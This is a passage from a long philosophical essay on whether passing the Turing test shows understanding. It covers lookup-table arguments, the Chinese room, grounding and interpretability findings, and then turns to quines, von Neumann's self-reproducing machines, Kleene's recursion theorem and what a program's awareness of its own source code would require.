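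Real judges, however, don't ask questions at random. In most of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the judges made small talk, and a table that only had to cover small talk would be much smaller than a complete one. A short game also needs a smaller table. If a judge sent four messages of fifty characters each, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, which would fit in the universe. So Shieber's proof applies better to a long, searching test than to the tests run so far.

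Even if small talk were twice as predictable as ordinary English, a lookup table covering 200 characters of it would need about 10³⁰ entries. LLaMa has fewer than 10¹³ bits, so it is far too small to contain such a table.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque made a similar point about arithmetic in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). He imagined a person who cannot add but has a book that lists the answer to every sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it could not exist. A short book could produce the same answers, but it would have to contain instructions for adding the digits column by column and carrying, and anyone who learned to follow them would have learned to add. That seems right for addition, which involves little more than following the method. It is much less clear that following a compact method for conversation amounts to understanding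 what the conversation is about.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that sceptics cannot claim that no possible program would pass, since a table exists in the mathematical sense for any test of fixed length. Someone who thinks that machines will never pass has to claim that any program able to do so would be too large or too slow to run. The important distinction is between programs whose size or running time grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table's size does, and programs for which both grow at a manageable rate.

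A real machine that passes a demanding test must therefore compute its answers from something far more compact than a list of conversations. This rules out the complete table, but not every unintelligent mechanism. Block suggests that a hybrid with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. McDermott excludes such hybrids from his discussion because nobody has said what the tricks would be. Shieber writes that his argument defeats only Block's objection to the test, and that some other objection might succeed.

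### Why Block thinks that size doesn't matter

Block replies that his argument needs only a conceivable machine, since one imaginary exception is enough to refute a definition. He adds that the machine might be physically possible somewhere, if matter there were infinitely divisible and a head-sized space could hold unlimited information. Shieber answers that current physics limits the information in a region by its surface area, however finely its matter divides. The machine is still just as conceivable, although this limit makes it harder to build.

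So Block's refutation of the definition stands, but Turing offered no definition. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's view that Turing claimed only that a machine that does well in the game thinks in the actual world. McDermott says he can't see what difference other possible worlds make. They make a considerable difference if passing is evidence of thinking rather than a definition of it. Matching fingerprints are good evidence that two prints came from the same person, even though we can imagine two people with identical fingers. In the same way, a lookup table that couldn't actually exist gives a judge no practical reason to distrust a pass.

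One could also amend the definition to require that the machine be compact as well as fluent, as Dowe and Hajek propose (reported in Shieber 2004). Block had already considered a similar amendment and thought it conceded his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what goes on inside the machine. He also suspected that such conditions could exclude people, whose brains may only postpone an exponential explosion long enough to cope. Shieber accepts the added condition but points out that a judge can check it from outside by keeping the conversation going long enough.

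### French's objection that the test is too hard

The cognitive scientist Robert French made the opposite complaint in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), that an intelligent machine would fail the test if it had not lived as people do. By subcognition he meant the associations that operate below our awareness. For example, people recognize the word "butter" faster if they have just seen "bread". They can also rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, though they might struggle to explain their rating. A judge could collect reaction times and ratings from ordinary people before the test and see which player matches them. French thought that a machine would match them only if it had experienced the world as people do, so the test would detect a human kind of life.

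The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fails as an objection to Turing, because he didn't claim that a machine must pass the test to be intelligent. If French is right, failing the test is even weaker evidence that a machine lacks intelligence than it seemed, and passing is more impressive.

French's forecast has held up poorly so far. Language models have not lived as people do, but questions about human experience did little to help the San Diego judges identify them, presumably because people's associations leave traces in what they write. However, these judges lacked the figures that French's method requires them to gather in advance, and the artificial delay before each reply would have hidden differences of a few thousandths of a second in response time. Nonsense words were associated with more accurate verdicts in those games, and they somewhat resemble French's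 "Flugblogs".

### Proudfoot's reading

Block and French both treat intelligence as a property of the machine that a judge can be wrong about. Proudfoot reads Turing as holding a response-dependence view, in which whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how judges react to it.

Proudfoot's reading seems to make the look-up table a thinker, since judges would react to it as they would to Aunt Bertha. She answers that Turing was concerned with real machines, and that some theorists have argued that no such table could pass in the actual world. Her reading therefore depends more on the arithmetic than the evidential reading does, because if the judges' reactions help to settle whether a machine thinks, only the table's impossibility keeps it from counting as a thinker. On the evidential reading, passing is only evidence of thinking, so a table that passed would be a misleading case.

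Block's objection to any view of this kind is that whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible its judges are. Joseph Weizenbaum invented ELIZA, and his secretary wanted him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Proudfoot can set that case aside, because the secretary was not playing the game and had no reason to be suspicious. The San Diego games are harder to set aside, because their judges knew that one player was a machine. If their reactions count, GPT-4.5 became a thinker when it was given the persona prompt, even though its weights did not change.

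How much the judges know also matters. Turing remarked in his 1948 report that one person might consider an object intelligent while another did not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour. A judge who talked with Aunt Bertha for an hour and then saw the lookup table would probably change their mind. If the later reaction counts, the machine's inner workings matter, and Proudfoot's reading comes close to Block's conclusion.

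## Does passing show understanding?

Learning that Aunt Bertha's replies come from a lookup table might change a judge's mind about whether she understands, but it wouldn't make the replies any worse. So people must mean more by understanding than giving good replies. They use the word in at least three senses, and a machine could satisfy one without the others.

The least demanding sense of understanding is competence. A student understands fractions in this sense if she reliably answers varied questions about them, including kinds she hasn't met before. A stricter sense requires an internal model, a representation of the subject that explains why the answers come out right. Two taxi drivers may both get passengers across town, one using memorized routes and the other a mental map, but only the second can work out a new route when a street is closed. The third sense is meaning for the system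 itself. A reading of 39 degrees means a fever to a nurse but nothing to the thermometer. Some philosophers think words can mean something to a system only if it has felt experience, so in their view this kind of understanding requires consciousness.

### Questions about a sonnet

Jefferson demanded that a machine have experiences, writing out of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, in its extreme form, this view implies that nobody can be sure a machine thinks without being the machine. By the same reasoning, each of us could be certain only of our own mind, a position called solipsism. Turing pointed out that we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game rather than become a solipsist.

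He then imagined the oral examination. The candidate's sonnet opens by comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the candidate answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to include things like a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

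The examination is good evidence of competence. It is also some evidence of an internal model, since the candidate has to combine facts about metre, mood and the calendar to answer questions that nobody could fully foresee. But it is little evidence of whether the candidate feels anything about summer. Turing more or less conceded this when he wrote that there is a mystery about consciousness, but that we needn't solve it to answer his question. The examination would also be easier for a language model than it looks, because the line is Shakespeare's and people have been writing about it for centuries, so a new poem would make a better test.

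Someone who rejects solipsism has more than behaviour as evidence that other people understand. We know that other people, unlike computers, have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the program performs. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, which the story doesn't mention, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

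Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a closed room, knowing no Chinese, and people pass him sheets of Chinese characters that contain a story and questions about it. An English rule book tells him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. The rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know that he is answering questions, or that any of the characters stands for a hamburger. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the story either.

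He later put the argument in a more general form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* dates to 1984:

1. Programs are syntactic. They operate on symbols by their form, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have semantics. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax alone can't produce semantics.
4. So running a program can't by itself produce a mind.

Unlike Block, Searle meant his argument to cover every program, including one that copies the firing of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He pictured a man carrying out that program by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines. He thought that brains produce understanding through their biology, and that it was a question for science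 whether some other material could do the same.

Few of Searle's critics deny that thoughts are about things, but several object to the first premise because a running program, unlike one printed on paper, is a physical process with causes and effects. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument with one in which recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle could reply that a cake is crumbly because of its flour and butter, and that carrying out the recipe with water pipes would not produce a cake. The parody shows that a running machine can have properties its program lacks on paper, but it doesn't show that understanding is one of them.

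The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that syntax can't produce semantics. The Chinese room is meant to support that premise, but it does so only if nothing in the room understands Chinese.

### Who or what in the room might understand

According to the systems reply, the man is only a component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle also accused his critics of assuming what they had to prove. Their only reason for crediting the system with understanding was that it could pass the Turing test, and the dispute was over whether passing is enough.

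The philosopher David Cole and Block both thought that memorizing the rules would result in something more like two people in one head, and would not turn the man into the system. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers won't describe Searle, and his memories and opinions play no part in producing them, so if anyone understands them, it is someone other than Searle. This is the virtual mind reply, which holds that a running program may create a mind distinct from the machine, much as one games console can run two characters with incompatible abilities. The reply suits language models better than it suited Schank's program, because the same weights can answer as a shy 19-year-old or as a polite assistant.

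These replies reveal a gap in the argument that programs can't understand, but they don't prove that programs can. The man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing in the room understands it, since an English speaker understands English even though no single neuron in their brain does. But this doesn't show that the room contains a second mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never properly answered the virtual mind reply, while the physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that an understanding could exist alongside the man without affecting his own consciousness.

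Our intuitions about the room may also be unreliable because everything in it happens so slowly. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Running a language model by hand would be slower still. To produce one word or part of a word, LLaMa-3.1-405B needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 405 billion weights, so a person doing one operation a second nonstop would need about 26,000 years. Intuitions about whether such a slow process involves understanding are hard to trust. Maudlin seems right that slowness alone doesn't rule out understanding, since we would still understand our own languages even if aliens thought much faster than we do.

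Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room argument. Their fluency alone can't do this, because his argument already assumes that the room is perfectly fluent. A language model could still count against his argument if studying its internals revealed something that deserved to be called meaning.

### Robots, grounding and an octopus

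Other critics agreed that the room understands nothing, but blamed its isolation from the world. If engineers put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, it might learn what a hamburger is as a child does, by seeing and handling one. Searle noted that critics who make this "robot reply" already concede that manipulating symbols is not enough. He also argued that the robot body would not help, because the man could sit inside it, receive the camera's signals as more meaningless symbols, and send out symbols that move the arms, without knowing where the signals came from or what his symbols did.

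The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered Searle in 1980 that a man in the robot's head might be the wrong kind of link with the world. One bad link doesn't show that every link would fail. This is a fair reply to the example, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind of link was, and he later distanced himself from this version of the reply.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the missing link grounding. A symbol is grounded if the system can connect it with what it stands for by perceiving and acting, not only through other symbols. Someone learning Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would go endlessly from one unknown character to another. Harnad agreed with Searle about the systems reply, and by 2012 he was arguing that even a grounded robot would lack the feeling of understanding. He had also wondered whether any machine could pass the Turing test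 without using abilities to sense and move. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which handles only text, competed well with humans in fifteen-minute games, so short conversations, at least, don't seem to require those abilities.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the idea of grounding to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the line and answers in place of one islander. It does well at small talk. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can pass by replying with vague praise. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded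 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

The bear story has proved a poor forecast of what text-trained systems would be unable to answer, since today's models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that the models were trained on a great deal of text about both, while the octopus learned only from two people's chat. Many recent models were also trained on images, so they are less like the octopus than the models of 2020 were. The claim about meaning is harder to test, because good advice doesn't show whether the words refer to anything for the system that produces them.

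The answer depends partly on one's theory of meaning. On internalist theories, a state inside a system can represent a kiwi because of its connections to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". A model could learn such connections from text. Externalist theories require a suitable causal connection with actual kiwis. Language models have an indirect connection, through people who saw kiwis and wrote about them. Most people outside New Zealand also know kiwis only secondhand, although they have at least seen other birds.

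### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Competence is easier to test, because nobody first has to settle what meaning is. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked when an exam designed for people is also a fair test of a model. Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

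They formally define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation would get entirely right. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages, if it gets every keystone question right but its interpretation differs from the correct one somewhere else.

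To look for such cases, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, producing examples on request, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

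Two further tests checked whether nine models gave consistent answers. In one, the model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. In the other, it wrote and answered new questions related to a benchmark question it had got right, then marked its own answers. Where guessing would give 50% accuracy, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate, so a score of 1 is equivalent to chance. The right-hand column of the table reverses the doubling.

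| Task | Published rate | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example to order | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Classify its own example | 0.22 | About 11% |
| Mark its own answers | 0.62 | About 31% |

The averages hide large differences. GPT-4o contradicted itself about its own examples in roughly 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, in fewer than 2%. But o3-mini was no better than average at marking its own answers. The error can also be in the marking rather than the answer. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

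Mancoridis and colleagues count this as misunderstanding too, because a marker who understood the concept would have accepted the answer. Their definition is demanding, since a single wrong label makes f differ from f*, and an isolated slip therefore counts just as a deep confusion does. They also report no scores from people on the same tasks, although they give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Plenty of students can recite a definition they can't use, which is what Turing meant by learning something "parrot fashion". The researchers partly addressed this worry by simulating tougher keystones, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. Passing these made only a modest difference to how well models did on further examples.

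The models are old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But a good explanation is still weaker evidence of competence from a model than from a person, and a judge who wants to know whether a witness can use a concept should set a task that requires using it.

### Looking for a model inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also look inside a network for whatever produces its answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the field's findings, when interpreted through a theory of understanding, make it "increasingly untenable" to say that language models merely imitate patterns. They divide understanding into tiers instead of treating it as either present or absent. They also find that models, unlike people, rely on many dissimilar mechanisms at the same time.

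One of the clearest examples of an internal model comes from a small network that plays the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it in 2022 on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could tell from the network's internal activity which squares held which discs. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network chose moves that were legal in that position. This shows that the network was using its representation of the board to choose moves, which the researchers could not have established by reading the activity alone.

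In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a similar result for a full-sized language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced that activity with activity that represented California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Other networks perform well despite having a poor model of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always suggested legal turns, but the map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets that don't exist, and the networks performed worse when detours forced them off their routes. In 2025 Vafa's group trained another network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well. When they trained it further to predict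 the forces on the planets, its answers implied a law of gravity nothing like Newton's.

These results are compatible, because whether a network forms a good model seems to depend heavily on what it trains on. In the taxi study, the same methods showed that a network trained on randomly played Othello games had a coherent model of the game, while one trained on championship games did not. All of these networks except Claude were small and built for one job, so their results may not apply to large language models. The Dallas experiment used a large model but traced only a short chain of facts. Most likely, language models have real internal models of some subjects and rough or patchy ones of others. This would fit the potemkin results, since a language model might use one mechanism to define a rhyme scheme and another to choose the next word of a poem.

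### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes on the basis of behaviour. They point out that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes it, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes passing a Turing test and basic literacy. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers.

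Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* includes the objection that benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them doesn't entail general intelligence. Even if it did, general intelligence would not guarantee understanding in every sense. Chen and colleagues hold that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. As the philosopher Ali Hasan remarks in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, this conflicts with Searle's argument, which they don't address. The man in Searle's room could also correctly answer questions about what would happen in different circumstances. But their definition is reasonable for internal models, as opposed to meaning, since the taxi network's bad map was exposed partly by how the network coped with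 changed circumstances.

Maudlin, also in the Daily Nous comments, rejects the idea that humans and machines should be judged by behaviour alone. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit was grown, but not if the shop is known to stock convincing fakes. Similarly, what we know about how a computer was built should affect what we infer from its conversation. This is a good reason to give a machine's behaviour less weight than a person's, but not to ignore it. Maudlin goes too far when he says that language models prove that an unintelligent system of manageable size can produce good answers, because this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

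Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, makes a stronger claim about the same asymmetry. We don't fully know how human minds work, but we know that language models work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", and he thinks this explains their behaviour without appealing to understanding. In his view, establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

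That requirement looks too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people say in terms of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever understood anything. "Token prediction" describes the task the network trained on but doesn't explain how the network learned to do it. The Othello network also learned by predicting what comes next, and did so by keeping track of the board.

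### What a pass supports

If understanding means competence, passing the Turing test is direct evidence that a model can hold the kind of conversation the judges chose, which was mostly small talk, but it is a poor measure of anything wider. A new prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so the win rate depends on more than what the model had learned. Expert-level problems test competence better, provided they require a model to apply what it can explain.

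A pass is weaker evidence that the program has an internal model of the world. No real look-up table could pass a long and searching test, but the replies might come from one coherent model or from a collection of partial ones, and in an ordinary chat the conversation may turn to another topic before the gaps show. Judges could learn more by changing the circumstances of a problem several times and checking whether the answers are consistent with each other. Researchers have to intervene on the network itself to find out what produces those answers.

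Passing the Turing test settles very little about whether a machine means what it says or experiences anything. Internalist and externalist theories of meaning can both accommodate the same conversation, so a pass can't show which is right. Asking the machine doesn't help much either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT claimed in 2024 to understand English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it. Language models learn from what people have written about experiences such as grief and eating strawberries, so they would learn to talk about them whether or not they felt anything. GPT-4.5's success in the test therefore gives someone who doubted that it had feelings almost no reason to change their mind.

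## How a program can contain its own source code

Turing expected machines to predict the effects of changes to themselves, and for that a machine would need a complete description of its own program. In *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case sets out an argument that seems to show no machine can have one. Suppose a machine contains a complete model of itself. Because the model is part of the machine, it has to include a model of itself, which has to include another, and so on without end. The machine would then be infinite, which no machine is.

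The mathematician John von Neumann ran into the same difficulty because a machine of any size was too small to hold its own description. In his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), edited by Arthur Burks, he considered machines laid out on an endless grid of square cells. A description of such a machine lists the state of every cell in a rectangle, plus six numbers for the rectangle's size and position, with commas between entries and a full stop at the end. A rectangle of 100 cells therefore needs a description at least 212 cells long.

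A program can have its own text without storing a copy, as long as it can produce one. Both arguments are still right that a finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else.

### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that prints its own complete text without reading it from a file. This one is in the programming language Python:

```python
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
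```

It is 31 characters long and consists of two statements with a semicolon between them. Python runs it as follows:

1. The first statement stores the 16 characters between the quotation marks under the name `s`. Python doesn't carry them out, because at this point they are only text.
2. The second statement works out `s%s`. In Python, a text followed by a percent sign and a value means "fill the blank in this text with this value". Here the text is `s`, and so is the value.
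3. The blank is `%r`, which Python replaces with the value as a programmer would type it, including the quotation marks. The beginning of the text, `s=%r`, becomes `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)'`.
4. Python turns the double percent sign into a single one, so the rest of the text becomes `;print(s%s)`.
5. The `print` command displays the result, which matches the program character for character.

The program uses one string twice, as instructions to the left of the percent sign (a template for what to print) and as data to the right (the text that goes in the template's blank). This avoids a regress because the string contains a two-character blank instead of a copy of itself. The program fills the blank when it runs, so 16 stored characters are enough to produce 31.

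*The Recursion Theorem* (Finlayson, 2025) gives an English equivalent, the command "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes:" followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who obeys the command writes out its whole text.

### Von Neumann's double use of a description

Von Neumann had worked out this double use of a description by 1948, before programmers were writing quines. He imagined a machine floating among loose parts, such as girders, switches and artificial muscles, which it could pick up and join together. The machine has three units:

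- Unit A builds any machine X from a description of X, written as a chain of parts that stand for zeros and ones. It uses up the chain as it works.
- Unit B takes any such chain and makes two copies of it.
- Unit C directs the other two. It has B copy the description and A build X from one of the copies, then attaches the other copy to X and cuts both loose.

None of these units can reproduce itself. But if the machine receives a description of A, B and C together, it builds an exact copy of all three units and attaches a copy of the description.

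Von Neumann insisted that this "is not a vicious circle," because he had specified the three units to work for any X before he chose the machine itself as X. The quine is not circular either, because its second statement would also fill the blank in any other template.

The description covers A, B and C but not itself. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it, so the new machine gets its own copy without the description having to describe itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, also credits this dual use with avoiding an infinite regress. This arrangement also solves the problem of size, because the description sits outside the rectangle it describes, and B, though small and fixed, can copy a chain of any length. Von Neumann never finished the detailed design for the grid, but Burks showed how to complete it. Umberto Pesavento,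 in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes an implementation that uses its tape in the same two ways.

Von Neumann also considered random changes. A change to A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. The description can also cover a fourth unit, D, which can be any device. A change to that part of the description produces offspring with a different D, which they pass on to their own offspring. The quine can mutate in a similar way. If someone types `#`, which marks a comment in Python, just before the closing quotation mark, the program prints a version of itself with an extra `#` at the end. That version then prints itself exactly.

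### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program can do more with its own text than print it. With a small change, the quine counts its characters instead:

```python
s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))
```

This prints 41, the program's own length. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any other computation could replace the counting.

His recursion theorem says that for every computable function with two inputs, there is a program that behaves as the function does when its first input is the program's own text. In Kleene's notation, {e}(x) is the output of program e for input x. The theorem then says that for every computable function f there is a program e such that, for every x,

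{e}(x) = f(e, x)

Strictly, e is a number that encodes the program's text. If the computation on either side of the equation never finishes, neither does the other.

Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, points out that Kleene stated and proved this in two lines of a short note on another subject. The proof takes three steps:

1. There is a simple procedure S for building a value into a program. Given a program a with two inputs and a value b, it returns the text of a program that behaves as a does when its first input is b. In symbols, {S(a, b)}(x) = {a}(b, x).
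2. Write a program q that takes inputs t and x, works out S(t, t), and then computes f(S(t, t), x). This is possible because S and f are both computable.
3. Let e be S(q, q), which is q with its own text built in as its first input. Then {e}(x) = {q}(q, x) = f(S(q, q), x) = f(e, x).

In the last step, q appears once as a program to run and once as a value to work on, just as `s` appears twice in `s%s`. When e runs, it constructs S(q, q), which is its own text, and then uses that text to compute f. According to Moschovakis, when students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the procedure S.

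If f returns its first input, e is a quine. If f returns 1 when its two inputs are the same and 0 otherwise, e recognizes perfect copies of itself. The same method gives a short proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever halt.

Case gives an example that recalls the look-up table machine. For any computable function H, however fast it grows, there is a program that accepts more than H(n) numbers and rejects all others, where n is the program's length in bits. The program constructs a copy of its own text, measures n, computes H(n), and accepts every whole number from 0 to H(n). If H(n) is 2ⁿ and the program is 1,000 bits long, it accepts more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, too many for a table of them to fit in the program or even in the universe.

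Case acknowledges that self-reference doesn't let programs compute anything they couldn't compute without it. He values it because it makes programs and proofs short, and because in some mathematical games a player can win by using its own text. In any ordinary programming system, turning a program for f into the self-referring program e takes time proportional to the original program's length, and e runs nearly as fast as the original. Case adds that the theorem fails in some contrived programming systems, even though they can compute everything computable.

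The theorem implies that for any behaviour we can program, some program has that behaviour and also has access to its own text. It doesn't imply that every program already has this access. For example, there is a program, different from LLaMa-3.1-405B, that behaves just as LLaMa does but can also construct its own source code, including all the weights. Kleene's method would make this program about twice as long as the original, because it would hold the weights once as part of the program and once as data.

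### Case's transparent robot

Case illustrates the theorem with a robot that has a transparent front and faces a mirror and a writing board. The robot can see its whole mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board piece by piece, correcting for the mirror's reversal. It can then use the copy in any computation its designers have built into it.

Case accepts the regress argument against a complete model inside the machine. His robot avoids the regress because its copy is on the board, outside the robot, and so doesn't have to include a copy of itself. But Burks concluded from von Neumann's work that an automaton can contain a description of itself. They disagree mostly about what counts as part of the machine. Burks includes the stored description and Case leaves out the board, but either way the description covers only the rest of the machine.

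On his web page *Machine Self-Reference*, Case describes the robot as having complete low-level self-knowledge, meaning that it knows its own wiring diagram, flowchart or program text. He suggests that the robot may be philosophically important as a model of perfect self-knowledge. Higher-level self-knowledge is about behaviour, as when a machine knows that it computes an increasing function or a person knows that they are usually grumpy in the morning. Case considers the low level more basic, because a machine with its complete text and a powerful enough mathematical theory may be able to prove higher-level facts about itself.

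Case is right to call the robot's description complete, since it leaves out nothing in the program that determines what the robot does. People have no such description of themselves, because we can't observe our neurons and synapses by introspection. It is less clear that a copy on a board counts as knowledge, and Case says his model doesn't cover awareness or felt experience.

### Constructing the text, reading it or being handed it

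The robot's mirror is an idealization. Von Neumann doubted that a machine could safely examine itself, because probing its working parts might activate and change them before it finished. He also thought a machine would probably run into logical paradoxes if it tried to copy itself without a ready-made description. Neither worry applies to a program stored in a file, since reading the file doesn't alter it and having the source code doesn't create a paradox. A program can get its own source code in three ways, each of which can go wrong.

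| Method | What the program needs | How the text could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Constructing it | Code written for the purpose, as in a quine | Someone edits the code but not the stored string |
| Reading it from a file | Access to the right file | Someone edits the file after the program starts |
| Being handed it | A person or program that has the text | The supplier sends another program or an old version |

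A quine constructs its own text without outside help, but the result is correct only if the two halves of the program still match. If someone adds a space after the semicolon between the quine's two statements, the program still runs but prints the version without the space.

A program can more easily read its source code from a file, which takes one short command in Python. Finlayson lists this as against the rules for quines because it would make the puzzle trivial. For practical work it is usually the better method, since the program needs no special code to reconstruct its text.

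A program that is given a text as its source code can't verify that the text is correct unless it can also construct its own source code and compare the two, as Case's self-recognizing program does. A program that can do that doesn't need to be given the text.

How a program got its source code makes no difference to later computations, as long as the text is correct. Kleene's theorem shows that a program can always be written to supply its own source code, so it is easy for a program to have it. The one-line quine has all of its source code but does nothing to work out what that code means.

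## What awareness of one's own source code would require

A program can hold its complete text and be no more aware of it than a filing cabinet is of its files. To find out what awareness adds, we can start with possession of the text and keep adding conditions, asking each time whether a program could meet them all and still be missing something. This leads to five conditions:

1. **Access.** The program can read or construct its source code.
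2. **Recognition.** It treats the text as its own and not just as the text of some program.
3. **Causal connection.** Its description of itself changes when the program changes, and the program changes when the description does.
4. **Grasp.** It can work out from the code what the code will do.
5. **Use.** It can rely on what it has worked out when it plans and acts.

Newman's chess routine lacks access to its own code, because it overwrites one instruction without reading the others. A language model ordinarily lacks access too, since it can't read its weights. John McCarthy thought designers could easily provide it. His *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004) points out that a program can be allowed to read every part of the machine's state and memory, and concludes that programs could have much greater powers of self-awareness than people. A quine has access to all of its code, but uses it only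 as text to print.

### Knowing whose text it is

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until he realized the torn sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess".

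No description of Perry could have replaced the word "I". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. He imagines seeing a man with a leaking sack in mirrors at the ends of the aisle, without realizing that the man is himself. He could point at the man and truthfully say "he is making a mess", but he would then push his cart faster to catch the man. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, in which a soldier performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. The soldier could read every report of the battle without realizing that he was its hero.

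A program could be in the same position with its source code. Suppose it has two files and knows that one contains its own code. It might describe both correctly, line by line, without knowing which is its own. If it can construct its own text, it can compare the result with each file. But this won't help if the files are identical and the program needs to know which one it will run from next time.

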